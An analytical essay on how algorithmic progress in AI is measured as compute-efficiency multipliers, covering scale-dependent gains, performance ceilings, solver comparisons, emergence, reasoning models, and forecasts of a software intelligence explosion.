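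The LSTM baseline is the weakest part of the study. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size might have given the LSTM a better exponent. Their own paper describes a similar case, in which researchers long thought SGD far worse than Adam-type optimizers for transformers, until others showed that it does much better with very small batches. The study could also understate the transformer's advantage, because all the models read passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues suspected that transformers make better use of long passages.

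Earlier work is mixed. In 2021 Droppo and Elibol found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure transformers and hybrids of the two designs in how translation loss fell with more data. I therefore trust the direction of the result, and the range of about 6 to 26 at small scale, much more than any figure in the thousands.

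### Exponential progress or none

When multipliers depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline method. Suppose a developer trains the same transformer recipe with three times as much compute every year. Measured against an LSTM, with a multiplier that grows as T^0.42, the developer's efficiency rises by almost 60% a year, although the software has not changed.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only a few parts of the network work on each token, trained with exponentially growing compute. Their efficiency multiplier over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their multiplier over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2. The 63% is the rate at which LSTMs fall behind as training runs grow. It would mislead a forecaster who wanted to know how fast today's methods are improving,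 because a company could keep measuring rapid progress against the LSTM without improving its methods at all.

The zero estimate depends on a constant gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, cites two scaling studies with much larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary of the Gundlach paper, suggested why other studies might find less. According to the commenter, mixture-of-experts and dense transformers need very different amounts of text per active parameter, so a comparison that doesn't tune each one separately understates the difference. If the commenter is right, progress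 against dense transformers is above zero. The argument about baselines still holds, though, because a fixed recipe compared with itself has a multiplier of 1 at every scale.

Holding compute fixed removes the part of the gain that comes from larger runs. According to Forethought, the 21,400-fold gain shrinks to 155-fold if every method is compared at 10^18 FLOP, and efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. That rate comes almost entirely from the single switch to the transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer. The 13-month doubling time is also specific to comparisons at 10^18 FLOP.

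### The gain at fixed hardware

To judge whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, forecasters need to know how much new methods help when training runs stop growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to compare this with how much they help when runs keep growing.

An AI company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and improved methods. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is

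10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

Davidson guesses that companies calculate their gains this way. But the new methods had three times as much compute to work with, which would not happen if hardware were fixed. He therefore proposes a second calculation, in which the company also trains a scaled-down model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. This model is weaker, and the 2025 methods could match it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The gain is now

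(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

The 2.5 is the appropriate multiplier if hardware is fixed, because a company that discovers a new method then has to use it with the compute it already has. The other number also includes the extra advantage that the new methods gained when the company tripled its compute. Both are valid multipliers, measured at different points on the same pair of curves.

The correction to growth rates is moderate. The logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3, so an estimate of r based on the first calculation would fall by about a quarter. A longer interval between the two models makes the correction larger. Davidson gives the example of a mixture-of-experts design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small runs and 4-fold in runs of 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who dates the invention to the time of small runs, but measures its value after compute has grown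 a thousandfold, attributes to software a gain that came mostly from scaling up.

The choice of baseline is still partly open. If hardware had been fixed at 3 × 10^25 FLOP all along, the same new methods would have been worth 3.3. Using 2.5 makes sense if researchers found the methods while working at the old scale and if discoveries made at a larger scale would not be systematically better or worse.

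### When better algorithms need more compute

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case of scale dependence in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start from the usual way of measuring software when it isn't observed directly. Economists estimate productivity as the growth in output that labor and capital do not explain. AI researchers similarly assume that capability C equals software A times training compute T, and calculate A as C/T.

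The extreme case is a world in which better algorithms help only if compute grows too. A simple formula with this property, invented here for illustration, is

C = T₀ × (T/T₀)^a

where T₀ is the compute of today's largest run and a rises as researchers improve the algorithms. While T stays at T₀, capability stays at T₀ whatever happens to a. Suppose a is 1.5 and compute grows 100-fold. Capability then grows 1,000-fold, and the usual method credits software with the remaining factor of 10. A forecaster would conclude that software research pays well. Yet if compute had stayed fixed, the research would have achieved nothing, and AI systems doing more of it could not have started a feedback loop.

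Nobody in this debate believes the real world is quite like this, since the scale-independent changes in the ablations did save compute. But the example shows that past data on capability and compute would look the same whether software progress could continue without more compute or would stop when compute stopped growing. To tell which is true, researchers need to run old and new methods at the same set of scales.

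Scale dependence also affects how Cunningham and colleagues estimate the response of capabilities to software efficiency. They have no direct measurement, so they use the measured response to training compute, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase. This works if doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, but they acknowledge that it can fail if algorithms work better at larger scale.

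### How much it matters

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that scale dependence is a serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. His team at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and tested several inventions on a scaled-down, 165-million-parameter GPT-2. Three inventions that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. From the literature, the team estimated that the transformer gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson thinks that scale-dependent changes may account for about 99% of all historical gains, and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm them.

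The 99% is a rough judgment, because the team sorted inventions into the two groups using the literature and experiments on one small model, without testing each invention at several scales. One of the three scale-independent changes was FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as saving time and energy without reducing FLOP, so part of the 3.5 may not be a saving in training compute. Even so, the broad picture agrees with the MIT experiments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho also raises the possibility that much of the measured gain comes from scaling up a handful of changes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a transformer advantage that grows with scale, plus perhaps another tenfold gain from other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018.

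Davidson accepts that scale dependence counts against an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. He argues that companies probably compare each new model with methods only a few months old, and compute does not grow much in that time. The large corrections come from using a baseline as old as the LSTM. He is guessing about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the scaled-down comparisons that would show whether he is right.

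They also disagree about whether researchers can find scale-dependent improvements without large runs. Josephson reports Davidson's earlier objections that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though the world has room for fewer and fewer runs at the frontier scale. Josephson replies that an experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to a leading company's frontier run but would have been enormous a few years earlier, and may be large enough to reveal the effect. That reply also supports Davidson's position, because a company with fixed hardware would keep all those chips and lose only the improvements that first appear above its existing scale.

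DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from a Chinese company with restricted access to advanced chips, fits either view. Its final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while the largest Llama 3.1 model used 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Better methods evidently made up for a lot of missing hardware. But Josephson notes that the most valuable methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a very large run.

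Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each larger scale has its own useful algorithms, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at a scale nobody has reached. If hardware stopped growing after training runs reached 10^32 FLOP, AI researchers might then have many improvements to find that do not work at 10^27. This is possible, but it supports uncertainty more than faster progress, since there could just as well be few new algorithms to find.

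The argument also bears on proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall happened only because runs kept growing, a cap on compute alone would stay effective for longer. Plans that slow algorithmic research but let compute grow would then work less well, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

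## Capabilities the old method cannot reach at any budget

In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, LSTMs and transformers have the same lower limit on loss. An LSTM could therefore match any transformer with enough compute, so the efficiency multiplier is always finite. But some methods' performance levels off below the target. If the old method is one of these, no amount of compute is enough, and T_old(c) is undefined.

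A published multiplier rarely comes with a note on how anyone knows the old method's compute requirement. There are four possibilities.

| Situation | The old method | The multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | Somebody has trained it to the target | A measurement |
| Affordable | Nobody has trained it to the target, but somebody could pay for the run | A prediction that a run could check |
| Extrapolated | The run would take far more compute or data than anyone has used | A guess |
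| Out of reach | Its curve levels off below the target | Infinite or undefined |

Hernandez and Brown could measure the 44-fold gain for image classifiers because AlexNet itself had reached the target accuracy. An AI company can usually compare this year's recipe with last year's by scaling up the older one. The 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM era is a guess, because testing it would require training the old methods with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 400 times the compute of a 2024 frontier run.

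As computing gets cheaper, researchers can measure results they now have to guess, since a run that nobody can afford today may be routine in ten years. But if the old method's performance levels off as compute increases, cheaper computing will not raise that limit.

### A curve that levels off

Two invented methods show what happens near a ceiling. With training compute T in some convenient unit, the old method reaches capability 0.6T/(T + 1) and the new one reaches T/(T + 1). Both improve quickly at first and then flatten, the old method toward 0.6 and the new one toward 1. Solving each formula for T gives the compute requirements:

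T_old(c) = c/(0.6 − c)

T_new(c) = c/(1 − c)

m(c) = (1 − c)/(0.6 − c)

| Target c | Old method needs | New method needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.59 | 59 | 1.44 | 41 |
| 0.599 | 599 | 1.49 | 401 |
| 0.6 | No amount is enough | 1.5 | Undefined |
| 0.8 | No amount is enough | 4 | Undefined |

The new method needs only 4% more compute to go from 0.59 to 0.60, but the multiplier goes from 41 to infinity because the old method cannot reach 0.60 with any amount of compute. If the two curves differed only in slope, the multiplier would grow with scale but stay finite.

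Just below the old method's ceiling, the multiplier depends mostly on where researchers estimate that ceiling to be. If the old method levels off at 0.61 instead of 0.60, its multiplier at 0.59 drops from 41 to about 20, and its multiplier at 0.605, previously undefined, becomes 79. Benchmark scores are often uncertain by 0.01 or more.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how fast the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell. It halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months at 80%, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, at 88%. That last rate would be a 250,000-fold improvement per year. The 88% figure probably rests on very few models, so it is weak evidence of a true ceiling, but it shows how fast an efficiency multiplier can grow once the target is near the limit of the older designs.

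### The argument for undefined multipliers

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The efficiency multiplier at a target requires some compute budget with which the old method reaches that target.
2. For some targets that the new method reaches, the old method has no such budget.
3. At those targets, the efficiency multiplier is therefore undefined.

The first premise only defines T_old(c), so the dispute is over the second. A forecaster could write "infinite" instead of "undefined", but one infinite multiplier would make the average over many tasks infinite, along with any growth rate calculated from it. The conclusion is narrow, because in the invented example the multiplier at 0.5 is still 5, whatever happens above 0.6.

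The best evidence that an old method cannot reach some capabilities at any budget comes from training with a limited amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. To find out how well a method could do with unlimited compute but limited text, they fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text. They then increased compute by going over the text many times and training larger models.

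For a single model, with settings tuned at each size, loss followed the formula

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks toward zero as the model grows, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues then tried ensembles, in which they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each did better than 3.43. They estimated that infinitely many such models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for large ensembles.

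The multiplier of ensembles over single models is undefined at a loss of 3.40, because a large enough ensemble reaches that loss and no single model trained this way does. The single-model limit of 3.43 is extrapolated from four model sizes, but repeating the experiment with different random seeds changed it by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between it and the ensemble limit.

Kim and colleagues also combined larger models with larger ensembles. They estimated that the standard recipe they started from would need 5.17 times as much text to match this combination, even with infinite compute. The gain is therefore infinite when measured in compute but about fivefold when measured in data.

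Other work suggests that such ceilings are common when data is limited. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a formula in which a model trained on a finite amount of text cannot reach the lowest loss possible with unlimited text, however much compute it uses. The gap shrinks toward zero as the amount of text grows.

More text of the same kind may not be enough, though. In the formula used in *LLMs on the Line* (2025), the floor on a given test set depends on the training data. A model trained only on novels, even unlimited novels, would presumably have a higher floor on computer code than one trained on code. If much of recent software progress came from better data, as Patel and Han found at small scale, some of it may have lowered floors as well as saved compute.

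### Does enough compute always get there?

One reply is that any method, including the old one, can reach any target with enough compute. *GATE*, an economic model that treats effective compute as a good enough predictor of AI capabilities, relies on a similar idea. It cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods able to exploit more computation win in the long run.

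Brute force can solve any problem with finitely many possible answers if a computer can check each one, but this can take too long to be practical. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 combinations, and a computer that checked a trillion per second would need 40 billion years to try them all. Brute force can't solve tasks like writing a good summary of a novel at any budget, because nobody has a way to check the answers.

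Trying every answer is also a different method from the old one, since making an Atari-playing program bigger does not turn it into an exhaustive search.

In GATE, extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a cap. Below the cap, one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. If inference compute can grow at most 100-fold, and it takes two orders of magnitude to replace one of training compute, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP can at most match one trained with 10^31 FLOP. If a task is too complex for that, running the model for longer does not help, and the developer has to train a bigger one.

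The objection is right that people sometimes call a multiplier infinite when it is only enormous. But it doesn't apply to Kim and colleagues' experiment, where a single model has a ceiling because the text is fixed. Knowing that a sufficient budget exists is also little help to a forecaster if no one could ever spend it.

Efficiency comparisons miss some progress when they leave out targets that the old method could not reach. According to Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, so their 44-fold figure excludes whatever progress made that accuracy possible. They suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterward, and that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain or more. They didn't measure this and say that doing so would be hard.

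### Problems that old solvers could not solve

Optimization software allows a cleaner comparison, because the old programs still run and a problem is either solved or not. Linear programming finds the best values for many quantities under linear constraints, such as how much to ship from each factory to each shop at the lowest total cost. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of trucks, to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder.

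Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, giving the old ones up to 24 hours per problem. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. Among the problems that both generations solved, the new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Computers had also become about 20 times faster, so the total speed-ups were about 180-fold and 1,000-fold.

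Only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems were solved by both the old and new solvers. In the newest test collection, every old solver failed on the same 149 of 240 problems (62%) after running for a full day, while the new solvers solved them in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speed-up of about 830. Koch and colleagues call this figure misleading because it depends on when they stopped the old solvers.

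They showed how arbitrary such figures are by calculating the speed-up on the whole collection under different conventions. Researchers often record an unsolved problem as if the solver had finished at the time limit, or at 10 or 100 times that limit.

| Time limit | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Koch and colleagues compared two generations of solvers. They reported a 50-fold speed-up on problems that both generations could solve and, separately, a count of the problems that only the new generation could solve. They consider the newly solvable problems the larger achievement. Comparisons of AI paradigms could also report these two results separately, which would be more informative than a single multiplier.

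Earlier studies often used a time limit in place of the missing number. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The benchmark counted each unsolved problem as taking 30,000 seconds. They point out that this made the old solvers look faster than they were, because they hit the limit more often, so the true progress was probably faster.

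With unlimited time and memory, the old solvers could have solved most of the unsolved problems. They eventually solved every linear program in the test that the new solvers could, and exhaustive search can in principle solve a mixed-integer problem with bounded variables. But the comparison is a bad extrapolation, because extra time helped the old solvers so little that only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours.

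Speed-ups were also much larger on harder problems. A study that Koch and colleagues cite found a 12-fold speed-up in the solver CPLEX between its 1997 and 2002 versions, and a 528-fold speed-up on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

Memory can also impose a ceiling. In January 2008, researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle, because the suitable algorithms needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. In April 2009, a researcher solved it in 139 days by storing data outside main memory. Later, a large machine with modern software took 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues calculate a 200-fold speed-up over ten years, after "infinite progress in the first year".

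Researchers can also count solved problems instead of measuring time, which avoids having to estimate how long an old program would take on a problem it never finished. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 contest between solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solvers from 2019 on a computer from 1999 solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers on a computer from 2019, which suggests that software and hardware had contributed about equally.

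### Sudden jumps and pass-or-fail scores

Another objection is that a capability may only look new because of how researchers score it. This comes from a debate about emergent abilities, which Wei and colleagues described in 2022 as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, quotes their test for tasks that models learn from a few examples in the prompt, which is that performance is random up to a certain scale and then rises well above random.

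In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps could be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their case, scores jump when they count only fully correct answers, while the probability the model gives each correct token improves smoothly with scale.

If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, a 50% chance on each token gives it a success rate of 0.1% (0.5^10), so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Its success rate rises to 11% when the chance per token is 80%, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. A researcher who saw only the final scores would think that the ability had appeared suddenly.

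A method that keeps scoring zero on a pass-or-fail test may have hit a ceiling, or it may be improving in ways the score doesn't show, so the zeros don't prove that it can't do the task. For example, GPT-2 could not write working code, but a larger model of much the same kind could.

But the objection does not remove a ceiling that appears on the smooth measure. If the old method levels off at 90% per token, it levels off at 35% for whole answers. A target of 50% for whole answers requires about 93% per token, which the old method never reaches. The multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two methods' curves, so rescaling the vertical axis in the same way for both leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues found their ceiling in loss, the measure that critics of emergence recommend.

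According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, Du and colleagues have since redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack. If an ability requires loss below some threshold, a method whose loss cannot go that low will never produce it, however large the model. The second premise would then be true for that ability. This argument only covers abilities that depend on pretraining loss, though, and reinforcement learning adds abilities without changing that loss.

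Lu and colleagues are more skeptical. They think supposedly emergent abilities come from a mixture of linguistic knowledge, memory and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If so, a model may seem unable to do a task because of how researchers prompt it.

### Old methods that nobody tuned properly

Researchers can underestimate an old method by prompting or training its models poorly. If they spend years refining the new method and an afternoon on the old one, the old one's apparent ceiling may only reflect the lack of effort.

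Kim and colleagues found an apparent ceiling on performance that came from the training recipe's settings. With the standard recipe, going over the 200 million tokens too many times made loss worse, because the models memorized the text instead of learning general patterns. Bigger models didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The recipe used a weight decay of 0.1, which developers had largely copied from GPT-3. Weight decay pulls a model's weights toward zero during training, which discourages memorization. The best value for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With this change and matching adjustments to the learning rate and the number of passes, loss kept falling as models grew, up to the largest one.

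The new limit of 3.43 also came more from the training recipe than from the network. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single 300-million-parameter model that beat 3.43. A network of modest size could therefore represent predictions that the single-model recipe would not have produced at any size.

The strength of the objection depends on what counts as the old method. If the old method includes every setting and trick discovered later, few ceilings will survive, but much of software progress will also disappear, because better settings are part of that progress. Ceilings will be common and partly accidental if the old method includes only the settings that people used at the time. Hernandez and Brown's rule for scaling up an old method allows some tuning but nothing cleverer. Under that rule, the higher weight decay counts as part of the old method and ensembles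 probably count as part of the new one, in which case the ceiling at 3.43 stands.

The same uncertainty affects the solver comparison. Koch and colleagues ran every solver with its default settings. They acknowledge that the old solvers might have gained more from manual tuning, and that developers had tuned the new solvers heavily on the test collections. Both would exaggerate the progress. But the new solvers have more settings to adjust, so they might also have gained a lot from tuning.

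Researchers can reduce the problem by tuning the old method separately at several scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM, but they can't eliminate it because nobody can test every setting. Any claim that a method will never reach a target is therefore provisional, and without that kind of tuning it is better labeled "extrapolated".

### The same advance in old and new units

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson uses effective compute to forecast how far AI could improve its own software. The simulations hold hardware fixed and begin when AI systems have taken over AI research. Since effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, Davidson treats every tenfold gain as one year of progress. Davidson estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress. The simulations give about a 60%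 chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

Davidson writes that thirty years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". A reader objected in the comments that the second possibility made no sense, because effective compute is measured against the old paradigm and so rises by definition whenever capabilities do. The reader wondered whether Davidson meant that the increase would be infinite, because no amount of compute would be enough in the old paradigm.

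Davidson answered with an example in which the comparison gives a finite number. He supposed a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. Efficiency gains within the new paradigm might amount to only a couple of orders of magnitude, while the same progress would equal more than ten orders of magnitude in the old one.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that researchers in the new paradigm make training 16 times more efficient. That is four doublings, and each is worth a factor of 1,000 in the old paradigm:

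1,000^4 = 10^12

The same improvement is a 16-fold gain if a researcher uses the new paradigm as the baseline and a trillion-fold gain, or twelve years of progress at the recent pace, if they use the old one. A 100-fold gain in the new paradigm equals a gain of about 10^20 in the old one. Researchers who report these different figures are both right, and stating their baselines resolves the disagreement. Davidson's original sentence was confusing because it gave effective compute in the new paradigm but years of progress in the old one.

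The example has a steeper slope and no ceiling, so the old paradigm could match the new one in principle, but not in practice. Davidson assumes that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP, so an old-paradigm model that matched the 16-fold improvement would take 10^40 FLOP. At 10^21 FLOP per second, Davidson's figure for an AI company's computing speed, training would last about 300 billion years. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would also need about 2 × 10^20 tokens, far more than people have ever written. If developers can't produce that much useful data, the old paradigm's curve levels off for the same reason as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

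Very large multipliers also make sense only as gains in capability at fixed compute. Training takes at least one operation, so at a fixed target the multiplier cannot exceed T_old(c), the compute the old method needs. A 10^30-fold saving on a run of 10^28 FLOP would leave a hundredth of an operation. Davidson therefore treats the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as room to build better systems with the same compute, and thinks there may be much less room to build the same system with less. In Davidson's example, nobody could train human-level AI with the compute it takes to run GPT-4 once.

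The simulations assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years, which Davidson lists as a limitation. Progress could be much larger than the simulations suggest if a radical new paradigm emerged, or much smaller if the current paradigm stopped yielding improvements soon after AI took over the research.

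## Reasoning models measured against the models they were built on

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Its earlier models could already answer some of the same hard questions, so the efficiency multiplier for reasoning models is defined on at least some benchmarks.

### Learning from checked answers

A pretrained model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to make those chains more useful. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, which was probably its predecessor.

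OpenAI gave few details of the training, but DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had a pretrained model write 16 answers to each question. A program checked the final answers, and training made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of their group. DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason. The model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and its answers kept getting longer. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain evidently came from allowing longer reasoning. The model was still limited at writing and open-ended questions, where a program can't check the answer.

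### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They did this separately for each benchmark:

1. They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that predicts the score from pretraining compute.
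3. They took the reasoning model's score and read off the curve how much compute a purely pretrained model would need to reach it.
4. They divided that number by the training compute of the model without reasoning training.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the result for o1 was about 9. Strictly, the last step should be to divide by the reasoning model's own training compute. Ho and Berg think reasoning training added less than 20% to the total, so this correction would lower the result to no less than 7.5.

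They repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for the models o1-preview and o3. The o3 result is the most speculative because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, they assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Across these comparisons, the multiplier was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

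The result depends a lot on the benchmark. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Of the two mathematics benchmarks, OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME and Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

Ho and Berg left out other model families because too few of their models had known compute. DeepSeek's models were also hard to compare because the pretrained one, DeepSeek-V3, had partly learned from the outputs of an early version of R1, so the baseline already reflected some of the new method.

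About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning, so the multiplier for them is roughly 1. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken, and on a creative writing benchmark. OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. On most other benchmarks, reasoning models scored more than five points higher than the models they were built on.

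One likely explanation is that developers can most easily train a model on tasks where they can check its answers. An exception is AidanBench, which tests creative open-ended answers. There, o1 beat GPT-4.5, a model without reasoning training that had probably used more training compute.

### How the curve determines the answer

The multiplier is sensitive to the steepness of the fitted curve. Suppose a curve runs from 0% to 100%, and each tenfold increase in compute raises the log odds of a correct answer by 1.25. (The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) A base model that scores 50% has log odds of 0, and a reasoning model that scores 77% has log odds of 1.21. The multiplier is

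10^(1.21/1.25) ≈ 9

These scores are close to the ones OpenAI reported for GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond, but the slope is invented to give an answer similar to Ho and Berg's. The same two scores would give a multiplier of 16 if the slope were 1, and 6 if it were 1.5.

Later models in a family usually have more compute, but they also have better data and algorithms. The curve counts all of the resulting gains as gains from compute, so it is steeper than it would be if OpenAI had only made its models bigger. This makes the multiplier too small, and Ho and Berg acknowledge that they may have underestimated the gain for this reason. The Claude comparison could instead overestimate the gain, because the method would credit reasoning with any unrelated improvements Anthropic made to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

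The multiplier is more sensitive to small differences in score near the top of a benchmark. In the same example, a reasoning model that scores 95% has a multiplier of about 230, and one that scores 96% has a multiplier of about 350. A few more or fewer correct answers can therefore change the multiplier by about half.

Large multipliers also describe training runs that no one could carry out, which is a general problem with targets beyond the old method's reach. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4. Developers could generate synthetic text, but this would probably change the curve. A multiplier of 100 is therefore an extrapolation, unlike a multiplier of 2 or 3, which is a fairly ordinary prediction.

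The choice of benchmarks probably also overstates the advantage of reasoning models, since most benchmarks have short answers that are easy to check, like the questions developers use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly cautions that the faster progress on benchmarks since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

### Better training or longer thinking

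Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. A model that thinks longer can score higher without being better trained, and its users pay for the extra tokens on every question. Expressing the gain only as a multiplier in training compute attributes all of it to the training method, including any part that came from longer thinking.

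Ho and Berg tried to separate the gains from training and thinking. They calculated the multiplier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and divided one by the other. Training and thinking contributed about equally. Since the contributions multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a roughly threefold gain from each.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought this gave training too much credit, because the version without extended thinking still wrote longer answers than the base model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he used the same data but compared the models at equal length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used, and the points fell close to a straight line. From that line he estimated what the model would have scored with as few tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between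 that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer thinking.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A straight line can't be right everywhere, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ord tried sigmoids on Mock AIME and still found a much smaller gain from training than from thinking. He measured the gains in points, whereas Ho and Berg measured them in equivalent compute, so their splits between training and thinking would differ somewhat even if they had counted tokens the same way.

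Both splits start from the trained model and measure what longer thinking adds. Starting from the old model gives a very different result. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o1 using either a single answer per question or the most common of 64 answers.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on AIME | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1 on AIME | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% |
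| o1 on GPQA Diamond | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Voting with 64 times the inference compute raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points, leaving it 61 points behind a single answer from o1. By this measure, nearly all of o1's gain required reasoning training. Voting is a crude way to use compute, and one very long chain of thought might have helped GPT-4o more. Still, the comparison suggests that long thinking helps little if a model hasn't learned to use it. Ord similarly writes that reinforcement learning taught the model to use chains of thought up to 30 times as long. If the gain comes from combining training with longer thinking, there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

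A better-defined comparison gives both methods the same inference compute. If T(c, I) is the training compute a method needs to reach score c when it may spend I on each answer, the multiplier is

m(c, I) = T_old(c, I) / T_new(c, I)

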